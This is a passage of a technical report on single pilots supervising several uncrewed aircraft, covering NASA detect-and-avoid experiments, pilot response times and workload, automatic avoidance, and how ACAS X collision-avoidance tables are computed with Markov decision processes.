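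After a small reduction of two drones, people tended to rate the workload as high as before or higher than when the number had stayed the same, as if some of the earlier effort lingered. After a small increase, they tended to rate it the same or lower. Accuracy hardly changed in either case. When the number changed by eight, the difference in reported workload disappeared, but accuracy fell after every increase and improved after every decrease.

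Hunt and colleagues explain this as a mental reset caused by a large change, but that explanation is speculative. They had hypothesized that larger jumps would push workload further from its usual level, but the measured gap shrank instead. The task was also very different from a pilot's job, since software would normally report a missing drone and participants didn't have to do anything when one went missing.

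The loss of accuracy still matters for the handoffs that Wolter and Davikoff discussed. A pilot in trouble might pass eight normally flying aircraft to a colleague, who would become worse at spotting problems but feel no busier. If that also holds for trained pilots, a team should hand over aircraft a few at a time when it can, and should not rely on the receiving pilot to say when there are too many.

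## NASA's test of pilots with one, three and five aircraft

NASA had military drone pilots keep several simulated aircraft away from other people's traffic, a job that neither the Predator pilot nor the swarm commander had. It presented the first results in September 2018, and Monk, Rorie and colleagues published the full account in 2019 as *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. At the time, the US standard for detect and avoid assumed that each pilot had only one aircraft. The researchers kept the standard's alerts and guidance, added no automation, and tested whether pilots could still avoid traffic with three or five aircraft.

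### Forty minutes over northern California

Each pilot flew three 40-minute trials, with one, three and five aircraft, in an order that varied between pilots. The pilots averaged 1,701 hours with uncrewed aircraft and 1,292 hours with crewed ones. The simulated aircraft behaved like the MQ-9 Reaper and cruised at 110 to 140 knots. The surrounding traffic imitated a busy day in the airspace of the Oakland control centre in California. A retired controller and two light-aircraft pilots ran this traffic.

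The pilots' first priority was avoiding traffic, but they also had surveillance missions to complete. The map showed 18 places to watch. The pilot sent an aircraft to one of them, made it circle in a prescribed pattern for four or five minutes, timed this with a stopwatch started by hand, filled in a checklist and chose the next place. Twice in each trial, the pilot received a message with an urgent camera task, such as photographing a traffic accident, and only one aircraft carried the camera. The pilot also received messages requesting status reports.

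Each trial also contained six scripted conflicts, however many aircraft the pilot had, and each would end in a loss of well clear if the pilot did nothing. Keeping the number fixed shows the effect of dividing attention between aircraft, but leaves out the extra conflicts that more aircraft would normally bring. Six conflicts in 40 minutes is nine an hour, close to the ten an hour that one pilot could comfortably handle in the first section's illustrative queue.

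### Yellow and red alerts

The detect-and-avoid standard has three levels of alert for traffic that needs the pilot's attention. A preventive alert ("Traffic, Monitor") marks an aircraft that will pass nearby, 450 to 700 feet above or below, and the pilot only has to watch it. In this experiment, a yellow corrective alert ("Traffic, Avoid") came about 55 seconds before the predicted loss of well clear, 20 seconds later than in the first section's example, but the pilot still has time to consult the air traffic controller before turning. A red warning comes at 25 seconds, and the pilot must manoeuvre at once and tell the controller afterwards. The software sounded a new alert each time a threat became more severe.

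The standard measures the time margin with a quantity called modified tau:

modified tau = (r² − D²) / (r × closing speed)

Here r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft and D is the 4,000-foot horizontal margin, or 0.66 nautical miles. The aircraft lose well clear when modified tau falls to 35 seconds while they are on course to pass within D of each other and are inside the vertical margin. Two aircraft approaching head-on at a combined 250 knots would lose well clear 2.6 nautical miles apart, so a loss of well clear is not necessarily a near miss. The yellow alert would come at about 6.4 nautical miles.

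NASA's DAIDALUS software (Detect and AvoID Alerting Logic for Unmanned Systems) showed the pilot which headings and altitudes to avoid by colouring them. It projects the paths of other aircraft in a straight line at their present speed, then calculates what would happen if the pilot's own aircraft turned to each possible heading or moved to another altitude within 3,000 feet. A red band marks headings that would lead to a loss of well clear within 25 seconds, and a yellow band marks those that would do so within 25 to 55 seconds. Headings without a band are safe. If no safe choice remains, everything turns red and the software recommends the manoeuvre that gains the most distance.

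With the bands, the pilot makes the decision, picking a heading in a gap, entering it and pressing "Send". The main display showed traffic and alerts from the viewpoint of only one aircraft at a time, the one "in focus". Small panels along the top, which the researchers called baseball cards, showed the height, heading, alert status and nearby bands of each of the other aircraft. When an alert sounded for an aircraft out of focus, the pilot had to find its panel and click on it before sending a command. In the trials with three and five aircraft, half of the six conflicts involved an aircraft out of focus. Two of the six began at the same moment, one for the aircraft in focus and one for another.

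### Few losses, with one pilot left out

| | One aircraft | Three aircraft | Five aircraft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Losses of well clear | 0 of 86 conflicts | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
| Response to a single conflict, aircraft in focus | 12.7 seconds | 12.2 seconds | 12.4 seconds |
| Response to a single conflict, aircraft out of focus | – | 14.3 seconds | 15.5 seconds |
| Response to two conflicts at once, aircraft in focus | – | 17.2 seconds | 17.0 seconds |
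| Response to two conflicts at once, aircraft out of focus | – | 30.5 seconds | 28.1 seconds |
| Time off course after a conflict | 46 seconds | 60 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Extra time circling after a mission's assigned time | 16 seconds | 76 seconds | 214 seconds |
| Missions completed per trial | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Response time is the time from the first alert to the pilot's first avoiding command. For a single conflict, it hardly changed with the number of aircraft. Finding and selecting an aircraft that was not in focus added two or three seconds, which matters little when the yellow alert gives the pilot 55 seconds. Response times to red alerts rose from 8.6 seconds with one aircraft to 11.2 with five, but the researchers could not rule out chance as the cause of this small difference.

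The pilots kept well clear in 99% of conflicts, a good result for people flying five aircraft by hand and close to what NASA had found in earlier tests with one aircraft. But there were too few losses of well clear to show much about the effect of flying more aircraft. Two losses in 89 conflicts would be unsurprising whether the true rate were 0.3% or nearly 8%. At the trial's pace of nine conflicts an hour, the observed rate of 2.2% would mean about one loss every five hours.

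The figures also exclude one pilot. In *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018), the number of pilots is sixteen in the abstract but fifteen in the method section, and fifteen fits the statistics. The researchers removed one pilot's data because the response times and rate of well clear losses were extreme outliers. This is a common way to stop one unusual person from distorting an average, but this pilot was unusually bad at what the experiment was measuring. A company would have to plan for such pilots too, through training, selection or software that steps in.

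One of the three losses happened because the pilot responded too slowly to a red alert in a trial with five aircraft. In the other two, the pilot avoided the traffic in time but then turned back to the original course too soon. None of the three was severe. The team attributed two further losses to a bug in the simulated aircraft and did not count them against the pilots, which is fair in a test of pilots.

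### When two alerts sound at once

Pilots normally dealt first with the aircraft already on the display. They sent it a command after about 17 seconds, then turned to the other aircraft and sent its first command about 30 seconds after the alerts sounded. By then, only about 25 seconds remained before the second aircraft would lose well clear, so its alert was about to turn from yellow to red. Some pilots did not notice the second conflict until the red alert sounded.

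The second alarm therefore worked as a safety net, but the delay suggests that the margin could run out quickly with more conflicts. If every further conflict took another 13 seconds, the pilot would reach a third aircraft after 43 seconds and a fourth after 56, just after it had lost well clear. This estimate extrapolates from two conflicts to four and ignores the time an aircraft takes to turn, though a pilot in a hurry might work faster. Four conflicts at once would be plausible with dozens of aircraft and a line of thunderstorms.

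Monk and colleagues considered improving the alert sounds and the display before they considered fewer aircraft. The pilots wanted alerts that made it clearer when two aircraft were in trouble, and a display that switched automatically to an aircraft with a conflict. Both changes would save seconds, but conflicts would still have to wait while the pilot resolved them one at a time.

### Work without an alarm

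Supervising more aircraft hurt mission performance much more than it hurt separation. With one aircraft, the pilot moved on 16 seconds after the assigned circling time ended, about as long as it takes to enter a new route and tell the controller. With five, the aircraft circled for an extra 214 seconds on a task meant to last four or five minutes. Rorie and colleagues report that 87% of missions ended within 30 seconds of the assigned time with one aircraft, compared with 25% with five. In 45% of the five-aircraft missions, the overrun was more than two minutes.

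A loud alert warned pilots of conflicts, but they had to remember to check a stopwatch to know when a mission had ended. Cummings and Mitchell had found the same kind of unnoticed delay. Part of the delay in NASA's experiment was probably deliberate, since the pilots had been told to put safety first and an aircraft could circle for a few more minutes while they dealt with a red alert.

Returning to course after a conflict was another task without a cue. Pilots often switched to another aircraft while the first was turning away from traffic, and no sound signalled when the first was clear. They had to remember to check it or notice that the alert had vanished from its panel. This explains why aircraft spent longer off course when the pilot controlled more of them. It may also have contributed to the two losses after early returns, although the researchers attribute those to pilots trying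 to keep the detour short.

Pilots with five aircraft still completed more than four times as many missions as pilots with one. The number of missions per aircraft rose from 2.9 with one aircraft to 3.1 with three, then fell to 2.5 with five. A pilot with five aircraft had 67% more aircraft than a pilot with three and completed 36% more missions. Whether that is worth paying for depends on the price of an aircraft and the wage of a pilot. Pilots followed the prescribed patterns almost as often with five aircraft (91% of cases) as with one (93%).

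The pilots put the comfortable limit at about three aircraft. Their workload ratings on a standard NASA questionnaire rose from 32 with one aircraft to 66 with three and 76 with five. One pilot called five "definitely the workload max" and suggested two-hour shifts because the work was exhausting. The pilots also took longer to answer questions about their aircraft, 81 seconds with five compared with 44 with one, though these figures come from only ten of them. Counting losses of well clear would not measure this strain, and a 40-minute trial is too short to show how it affects a pilot by the end of a shift.

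About 70% of the pilots said they would be comfortable with software that avoided traffic automatically when a threat needed immediate action, especially if they were already dealing with an emergency. Many also liked having a ready-made manoeuvre that they could approve, a form of management by consent. These answers support the case for leaving last-second avoidance to software. But in the experiment the pilots responded quickly to red alerts and had more trouble with the second of two yellow ones. Automation that acts only on red alerts would respond to such a conflict too late for a gentler manoeuvre and a call to the controller.

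### Failures the pilots did not face

In the experiment, alerts arrived on time, the bands were reliable, and the radio link to the aircraft never failed. The pilots flew every avoiding manoeuvre themselves, so they didn't have to monitor automation that might go wrong. The script kept conflicts away from the camera tasks, when the pilots would have been busiest. Before each trial, the pilot had to resolve several conflicts and complete several missions in a practice session.

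These choices were reasonable for a first test of displays, but they limit the result to a prepared pilot with a working system, which is a much easier situation than a failure. A pilot who lost the link could not have sent the command at all, and one who received no alert would have had to notice the conflict unaided, as with the stopwatch task. If pilots took minutes to notice that an aircraft had finished circling, there is little reason to expect them to spot traffic within 55 seconds without an alert.

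The simulated aircraft also had no collision avoidance system to command a last-second manoeuvre. Such a system might have limited the consequences of a slow response, but the pilot would have had one more system to understand.

### Letting software fly the manoeuvre

NASA was already discussing automatic avoidance while it ran the experiment. It held two workshops in 2018, in Washington in January and in Columbus, Ohio, in May. Participants in the first warned against designing for remote pilots without considering air traffic controllers. The second covered automatic collision avoidance, automatic return to course and the control of several aircraft. According to Rorie and colleagues, its participants did not settle whether software should lock the pilot out during an avoidance manoeuvre or how a display should rank alerts from a whole fleet, but agreed that designers had to consider partial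 failures of equipment or automation.

For its next experiments, the team proposed "working agreements", in which the pilot decides beforehand when software may act. For example, if one aircraft already has an alert and a second one gets an alert too, the software would steer the second away from its conflict. The pilot would still handle conflicts that occurred one at a time. This would directly address the 30-second delay, but only if the pilot always knows which aircraft the software has taken over.

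In March 2019, NASA tested automatic manoeuvres with pilots who had one aircraft each. The test imitated the resolution advisories of ACAS Xu, collision avoidance software for uncrewed aircraft that can order turns as well as climbs and descents. In the first part, five pilots of crewed aircraft followed the advisories by hand. *ACAS Xu Engineering Analysis Results* (Rorie, Sadler and colleagues, 2019) reports that the pilots took 4.5 seconds to command a climb or descent and 7.4 seconds to command a turn. The target was five seconds, so they were too slow in commanding turns even with one aircraft and nothing else to do.

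In the second part, software flew the manoeuvres for five military drone pilots. Once in each trial, it indicated that it had taken over but did nothing. The test plan, Sadler's *Automatic Execution of Collision Avoidance and Return to Course Analysis* (2019), had correctly predicted that pilots would be slow to notice. Pilots sent a command 6.1 seconds after the advisory when flying by hand and 14.9 seconds after it when the automation failed, including about 6.5 seconds to notice the failure.

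A 15-second delay could use up all the time that a TCAS II advisory gives an airliner's crew. The conditions also made the pilots' task easier. Each pilot had only one aircraft, with no other traffic and no missions, and after the first failure had good reason to expect another. A pilot with five aircraft, and software that had worked for months, would probably take longer.

The design of the controls made the delay worse. The software blocked pilots' commands until they clicked "Disengage", to stop them from accidentally working against an advisory. Four of the five pilots found this too cumbersome and wanted any new command to override the automation. All five wanted a clearer sign that the automation had failed and a sound when the conflict ended, but they still thought the automation was useful. Sadler, Rorie and colleagues (2020), in *Display and Automation Considerations for the Airborne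 Collision Avoidance System Xu*, add that three were highly comfortable with automatic avoidance and two were not, a split similar to that in the earlier interviews.

### From the simulator to real aircraft

Between July and November 2019, NASA repeated part of this work with real aircraft flying towards a Tigershark, a drone with a 22-foot wingspan. NASA's *Flight Test Series 6 Results* (2020) reports that seven military pilots, again controlling one aircraft each, all stayed well clear of the six aircraft they each met. The closest passed at 2,577 feet, after an accidental click delayed the pilot. That was not far outside the 2,200-foot margin for traffic that sends no signal.

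A small prototype radar, meant to find aircraft that do not broadcast their position, could not track them steadily in flight, a problem that had not appeared in the simulator. The team replaced it with software that simulated a small radar by taking the other aircraft's ADS-B signals and hiding those that such a radar would not have detected. The zero losses therefore show how pilots can perform with good information, which the prototype could not yet supply. In 20 of the 27 conflicts with this simulated radar, the alert was already red when the pilot sent the first command, often because the pilot had been talking to the controller.

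In separate flights, NASA's own test pilots followed the DAIDALUS bands through a long series of planned encounters. Of the 60 manoeuvres that the team could judge, 36 had resolved the conflict by the end of the turn. Manoeuvres failed most often because of the heading the pilot had chosen or because the other aircraft changed speed or direction, which the straight-line prediction could not account for. When the simulated radar had a range of 3.5 nautical miles, 72% of manoeuvres worked, compared with about 55% at shorter ranges. NASA suggested turning further beyond the edge of a band to leave room for error.

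A pilot with one aircraft can watch the first turn and correct it if the other aircraft turns too. In the 2018 experiment, pilots with several aircraft tended to look elsewhere as soon as they sent the command. Because the simulator's conflicts were scripted, leaving an aircraft alone during its manoeuvre may have looked safer than it would be in flight.

Later work gave more of the task to software. NASA, DARPA and the manufacturer Sikorsky flew two autonomous helicopters at each other over Long Island Sound, using NASA-designed avoidance software. Aerospace America reported that one of the programs looks three minutes or more ahead, and that no software failure required a pilot to intervene. Three minutes would give a remote pilot time to give consent, which is impractical at 25 seconds. But the flights tested whether the software could avoid traffic, and did not put one remote pilot in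 charge of a fleet.

### Beyond five aircraft

The 2018 team wanted to test ten or more aircraft next. Another NASA group, at the Langley Research Center in Virginia, has since asked operators about supervising ten. The operators each watched one drone in live flights and several in simulations, and the group then showed them still pictures of a display with ten. According to Aerospace America, the operators expected ten aircraft to draw their attention away from the rest of the control station, and the researchers concluded that going from four to ten would fundamentally change the task and probably require a new display. Opinions based on still pictures cannot establish a limit, but these are consistent with the workload that NASA's earlier pilots reported with five aircraft.

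Langley also began to study how an interruption affects a supervisor's knowledge of the other aircraft. In the design that Chancey and Politowicz (2024) describe in *NASA Study*, people watch recordings of two or four air taxis, stop to do a memory task, and then answer questions about where the aircraft are and what they will do next. This would test for a loss of awareness that response times can miss, since a pilot may resolve one conflict promptly but no longer know what the other aircraft are doing.

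*NASA, Boeing's Wisk Aero Make Self-Flying Aircraft Breakthrough* (Daleo, July 2026) reported on a simulation in which one person supervised three autonomous aircraft, the same number as the comfortable limit in 2018. According to Aerospace America, Wisk, Boeing's air taxi company, said four days of trials had shown that one supervisor could manage the three aircraft safely. The trials followed fixed routes under existing air traffic control procedures. AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft* lists measurements of communication, delays, situation awareness and workload, which add little evidence about avoiding traffic without a controller's help.

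In August 2025, NASA agreed on a programme with the cargo aircraft developer Reliable Robotics. *NASA Teams With Reliable Robotics On Large UAS Airspace Integration* (Alcock, 2025) describes three phases of simulation: detect and avoid with a person in the loop, loss of the command link, and arrivals and departures at airports. The pilots in the 2018 study never faced a lost link.

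## How collision avoidance software chooses a manoeuvre

When the link has failed or the remote pilot is busy with another aircraft, onboard software may have to choose the avoiding manoeuvre. The main example is ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems that MIT Lincoln Laboratory and other organisations developed with the FAA's support. *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, lists ACAS Xa for airliners, ACAS Xu for large uncrewed aircraft, ACAS sXu for small ones, and ACAS Xr for helicopters and air taxis. The US standards body RTCA published its ACAS Xu standard in late 2020, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Detect and Avoid Goes Autonomous*.

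### From rules to costs

TCAS II, the older system on airliners, uses rules to choose a manoeuvre. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes the main steps. The software extends both flight paths in straight lines. If the aircraft will soon pass too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical distance. It then orders the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that still leaves enough room. Modelling suggests that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft carries it, and about 62 if both do and both crews respond.

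The rules work less well when people do something the projection did not assume. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany because one crew followed TCAS while the other followed a controller's contradictory instruction. According to *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012), TCAS could have prevented the collision by reversing its advisory to the crew that was obeying it. Engineers later added a rule for that situation, but each new rule can affect the others in ways that are hard to predict. TCAS also alerts crews when nothing is wrong. In more than four years of US monitoring data, about half of all advisories came when two aircraft were passing each other 500 feet apart, as intended.

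The designers of ACAS X instead specified how bad each outcome would be and how aircraft are likely to move, and had a computer work out the best action for every situation.

### States, actions, chances and costs

The mathematical form of this problem is a Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions under uncertainty. It has four parts.

The state contains everything the software takes into account. For climbs and descents, it consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the two aircraft are too close horizontally. That time replaces all the horizontal positions and speeds, which keeps the number of states manageable. For turns, the state consists of the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, the previous advisory, and the time until vertical separation is lost.

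The actions are the possible advisories, including no advisory. The developers of ACAS Xu solved the vertical and horizontal problems separately because the combined problem had too many states, according to *The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024).

The third part is a set of probabilities for the next state, given the current state and the action. In the ACAS X model, the other aircraft accelerates at random, with small changes more likely than large ones, and the pilot responds after a random delay.

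Finally, each outcome has a penalty, which is very large for a near-collision. The penalty for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory is much smaller, but large enough to make the software less likely to do so unnecessarily.

The cost of an action is then

immediate cost + average cost of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities

The cost of a next state is the cost of the best action available there, which depends on the states after it. Dynamic programming starts at the moment when the aircraft meet, where the costs are known, and calculates the costs one step earlier, then two steps earlier, and so on. The 2012 version had up to 10 million states. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that an ordinary desktop computer needed about ten minutes to fill the table, which took up about 300 megabytes.

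### A small encounter with invented costs

Suppose that an uncrewed aircraft and a light aircraft are converging. The software divides altitude into levels 200 feet apart and makes a decision every 12 seconds, the time in which a climb of 1,000 feet a minute covers one level. If both aircraft are on the same level when they meet, they collide. All the costs and probabilities here are invented:

- a collision costs 1,000
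- a new advisory costs 50
- reversing an advisory costs 150
- continuing or ending an advisory costs nothing

Without an advisory, the uncrewed aircraft has a 50% chance of staying at the same level relative to the other aircraft, and a 25% chance each of drifting one level up or one level down. After an advisory to climb, it has an 80% chance of rising one level, a 10% chance of rising two, and a 10% chance of staying at the same level. An advisory to descend has the same probabilities in the downward direction.

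With 12 seconds left and no earlier advisory, the costs are:

| Position of the uncrewed aircraft | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 feet above | 0 | 50 | 150 |
| 200 feet above | 250 | 50 | 850 |
| Same altitude | 500 | 150 | 150 |

If the aircraft is 200 feet above the other, it has a 25% chance of drifting down into a collision. With a collision penalty of 1,000, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.25 × 1,000 = 250. A climb removes that risk and incurs only the penalty for issuing an advisory.

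The computer now goes back another 12 seconds. From 200 feet above, doing nothing leads to the same altitude (25%), where the best action costs 150, to 200 feet above (50%), where it costs 50, or to 400 feet above (25%), where it costs nothing. The average is 0.25 × 150 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.25 × 0 = 62.5. The same calculation for the other entries gives the table for 24 seconds:

| Position of the uncrewed aircraft | No advisory | Climb | Descend |
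| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 400 feet above | 12.5 | 50 | 180 |
| 200 feet above | 62.5 | 50 | 145 |
| Same altitude | 100 | 60 | 60 |

The software stays silent at 400 feet and orders a climb at 200. At the same altitude, climbing and descending are equally good.

The table also covers reversals. For example, an aircraft may have an advisory to descend but still be 200 feet above the other aircraft with 12 seconds left, because the other aircraft has descended too. The table assigns 800 to continuing the descent, 250 to ending the advisory and 150 to reversing to a climb, so the software chooses the climb, which has the lowest value.

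With more time left, waiting can be better even when the aircraft are at the same altitude. At 48 seconds, waiting has a penalty of about 47, compared with about 50 for an advisory, because the aircraft may drift apart without help. At 36 seconds, the penalties are about 55 and 51, so the software issues an advisory. The real tables also delay some alerts for aircraft at nearly the same altitude, which surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years.

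Choosing the penalties is a human judgement about safety. If the penalty for a new advisory were slightly more than 100 instead of 50, the software would wait at 200 feet with 24 seconds left. Waiting would prevent some alerts but add a 2.5% collision risk that an immediate climb would have avoided. According to Katz and colleagues, the ACAS X team spent 15 months adjusting and retesting the system.

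### When the position is uncertain

The example assumes exact altitudes. In flight, the software receives imperfect measurements, updated every second. ACAS X therefore assigns a probability to each of a set of possible states and uses these probabilities to average the costs in the table.

Suppose that with 24 seconds left, the software puts a 60% probability on being 200 feet above the other aircraft and 40% on being 200 feet below. A climb costs 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 145 = 88. A descent costs 107, and doing nothing costs 62.5. The software waits, although it would order a manoeuvre if it knew which aircraft was higher. If further measurements raise the 60% to 90% soon enough, a climb costs 59.5 and becomes the best choice. (The figure for waiting is a little too low, because the table assumes that the software will know the exact altitude at the next step.)

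The software can also add costs during the flight, for example to discourage a descent close to the ground. When several aircraft are nearby, it looks up the cost of each manoeuvre for each aircraft separately, then picks the manoeuvre whose highest cost is lowest. Katz and colleagues give the example of an aircraft with traffic at equal distances on both sides. A turn either way could be equally bad, so the software orders no turn.

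### Agreeing on who climbs

In the example, when the two aircraft are at the same altitude, climbing is no better than descending for either one. If both carry the same software and both break the tie by climbing, they will still be at the same altitude when they meet.

TCAS and ACAS X use a short message to keep two aircraft from both climbing or both descending. Each transponder has a unique address, and the aircraft with the lower address chooses first. It then sends "Do not climb" or "Do not descend" to the other aircraft, whose software adds a large penalty to the forbidden actions and picks the remaining action with the lowest penalty.

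Turns are harder to coordinate. Two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn right or both turn left, but if one is overtaking the other, they should turn in opposite directions. When their paths cross at an angle, the best combination is less obvious. ACAS Xu handles this with an additional table, which its developers calculated from another Markov decision process whose actions are the coordination messages.

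Small drones may be unable to exchange such messages. Balachandran, Muñoz and Consiglio, in *Implicitly Coordinated Detect and Avoid Capability for Safe Autonomous Operation*, write that explicit coordination would require a common protocol and reliable radio links between drones, which could make the drones much more expensive. They propose implicit coordination, in which the aircraft choose compatible manoeuvres without negotiating. Coordination between drones matters for ACAS sXu because the system avoids other small drones as well as larger aircraft, around obstacles and terrain, according to R&D World's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*.

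### Safety and needless alerts

Researchers measure safety with the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In simulations by Kochenderfer and colleagues, an early version of ACAS X had a risk ratio of 0.048, compared with 0.090 for TCAS, and issued 40% fewer alerts than TCAS.

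The software did worse than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, issuing 38% more advisories. The developers had not included these approaches in the model, so the software treated two airliners landing side by side as a possible collision. Even a table that is the best possible solution to the model can behave badly where real traffic differs from the model.

Flight tests can show where the simulation is wrong, but they cannot measure collision risk directly, because near-collisions are rare and too dangerous to stage in large numbers. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters in two major tests and found several performance problems, according to Katz and colleagues. Nine months of ordinary flights across the United States then led to further changes in the early traffic alerts and the tracking software. Unmanned Systems Technology's *UAS Airborne Collision Avoidance System Successfully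 Tested* (2018) reports flight tests of ACAS sXu at Griffiss International Airport in New York State. Rorie and Smith's *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr* (2024) describes NASA's helicopter tests of ACAS Xr with DARPA and Sikorsky, which ended in October 2023.

ACAS Xu also has to keep aircraft well clear, which it does less reliably. Its developers found a loss of well clear in about 10% of a large set of simulated encounters. According to Stroeve and colleagues, this happens because the developers optimised the tables to prevent collisions, then derived the earlier guidance from the same tables without optimising directly for the well clear margin.

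### The cost of a slow answer

Stroeve and colleagues simulated 72 encounters between two uncrewed aircraft, both equipped with ACAS Xu and flying at 120 to 140 knots. Each pair would have collided if neither pilot had acted. They ran every encounter ten times with random sensor errors and varied how the simulated pilots used the guidance for staying well clear. In the faster setting, 4.5 seconds usually passed between new guidance and the aircraft's response. In the slower one, the pilot also spent ten seconds talking to air traffic control.

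| Guidance that both pilots followed | Well clear lost with a 4.5-second delay | Well clear lost with a 14.5-second delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertical and horizontal | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| Vertical only | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Horizontal only | 13.8% | 21.4% |

Ten extra seconds of delay made a loss of well clear about five times as likely for pilots who used all the guidance. Pilots who ignored the guidance and followed only the resolution advisories, the last layer of protection, lost well clear in 69% of runs. That is far more reliance on the last layer than its designers would want, but none of those runs ended in a near mid-air collision when pilots followed both the vertical and horizontal advisories.

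An aircraft that executes a resolution advisory itself avoids most of the delay of waiting for a remote pilot. The standards allow one second for data to reach the ground, half a second to display it, five seconds for the pilot to respond to a first advisory and one second for the command to return, for a total of up to 7.5 seconds. Automatic execution is also more consistent. In a NASA simulation that Stroeve and colleagues cite, pilots complied with 94% of first advisories to turn, but with fewer than half once the software had updated the advisory several times.

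The table should reflect the faster response. Kochenderfer and colleagues show a simplified table that assumes a fixed five-second delay, so it contains no advisories in the last five seconds, when they would come too late to help. If the aircraft responds at once, a later advisory can still prevent a collision. The software can then wait longer in doubtful cases, which should reduce needless manoeuvres.

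### How long can the aircraft wait for its pilot?

*Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (Tabassum and Bai, 2021) handles a slow link without full automation by letting the aircraft wait for its pilot as long as that is safe. The method also uses a Markov decision process, but with only two actions, waiting and starting an avoiding manoeuvre. Solving it gives a map of the available waiting time for each position and speed of the other aircraft. If the pilot's command arrives in time, the software adjusts it to the current situation and tries to keep the kind of manoeuvre the pilot wanted. Otherwise the aircraft acts on its own.

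In 10,000 simulated encounters, waiting for the pilot caused no near mid-air collisions. The system that waited used the pilot's commands about 16% more often than one whose onboard software acted without waiting, and it carried them out the way the pilot preferred in 84% of cases.

This amounts to management by consent with a deadline. It could suit a pilot with several aircraft, because a busy pilot delays a command just as a slow link does. But Tabassum and Bai considered link delays of 0.2 to 10 seconds, while NASA's pilots took about 30 seconds to send a command to the second of two aircraft in conflict, so the aircraft would often have to act before the pilot responded. The waiting times also depend on preset probabilities for the other aircraft's turns and speed changes, and these probabilities may not match real traffic.

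### Two aircraft that cannot get past each other

A faster response can prolong a conflict. In one of Stroeve and colleagues' encounters, one aircraft was climbing and the other descending, on courses 45 degrees apart. With the longer response delay, they weaved a little and passed each other. With the shorter delay and perfect sensors, they turned away, turned back, met again and turned away again. They were still doing this when the simulation ended, five minutes after they would originally have met.

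ACAS Xu coordinates resolution advisories between aircraft but not the earlier guidance for staying well clear. Each simulated pilot moved away from the other aircraft and returned to course as soon as the guidance allowed, which recreated the conflict. Computer scientists call this livelock, when two processes keep reacting to each other and neither finishes. Random sensor errors ended the livelock in seven of ten runs, probably because the two aircraft mirrored each other less closely.

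A human pilot would probably notice the pattern and try something else, and a controller could tell one aircraft to hold its course. The simulation included neither a controller nor the right-of-way rules, so it overstates how often livelock would occur in practice. However, an operator with dozens of aircraft might want to automate the pilot's response, and Stroeve and colleagues warn that automation that strictly followed the ACAS Xu guidance could produce the same livelock.

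Current detect-and-avoid systems give guidance on how to get away from traffic but not on how to return to the route without causing a new conflict. For that, the software would need the planned route of its own aircraft, and preferably that of the other aircraft too.

### A lost link over Rotterdam

*Testing Operating Procedures for Large UAS with Detect and Avoid Capabilities*, by Bleakley and Sunil, studied an automatic return in a simulator at NLR, the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The drone manufacturer General Atomics paid for the research. The simulated aircraft was the company's SkyGuardian, which has a 24-metre wingspan. It carried TCAS II and could execute advisories automatically.

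In one scenario, the link failed as the uncrewed aircraft was climbing out of Rotterdam. The aircraft changed its transponder code to 7400, the signal for a lost link, and flew at 3,000 feet towards a planned holding point. A departing Boeing 737 came into conflict with it. TCAS issued advisories to both aircraft, but the 737's pilot had been told to ignore them. The uncrewed aircraft descended automatically. When the conflict was over, it climbed back to 3,000 feet and continued to the holding point, where it circled until the link returned.

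Afterwards, the participants discussed whether the aircraft should have stayed at the lower altitude instead of returning to its approved lost-link altitude. Returning could bring back the original conflict, but they expected TCAS and the controller to resolve it again. Staying low seemed worse because the aircraft might leave controlled airspace, or settle between two standard altitudes and force the controller to keep other traffic away from both. The controllers preferred an automatic return because they would know where the aircraft was going.

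The remote pilot did not know about any of this because the link was down and no traffic data reached the ground station. The pilot would have liked the controller to report the manoeuvre over the backup telephone. The controller could see the advisory on the radar screen only because the researchers had added a feature that Dutch controllers did not have in real life.

The experiment tested a single scenario with one remote pilot, one uncrewed aircraft and three retired controllers, so it shows that the procedure can work but not how often it would fail. TCAS II cannot detect aircraft without a transponder, so it would not have protected against a glider that lacked one. ACAS Xu can use radar to avoid such traffic. If a ground station failed while its pilot was supervising ten aircraft, which the experiment did not test, the controllers would have to handle ten lost links at once, and predictable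 behaviour would matter even more.

In another run, the remote pilot missed an advisory even though the link was working. An airliner descended early towards the uncrewed aircraft, and the pilot began a turn to avoid it. Seconds later TCAS issued "Monitor vertical speed", which sounds much like the milder alert "Traffic, monitor". The pilot did not notice the difference and kept turning. The turn did no harm, but it surprised the controller, who had expected a vertical manoeuvre or none.

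### Replacing the table with neural networks

An early version of the ACAS Xu tables took up more than two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce an early version of the table for turns in about three megabytes. The tables in the published standard take up five gigabytes.

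The software used 45 neural networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost. Each network has six layers of 50 artificial neurons. It takes the other aircraft's distance, direction and relative heading, along with both aircraft's speeds, and calculates a score for each of five actions: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or no turn.

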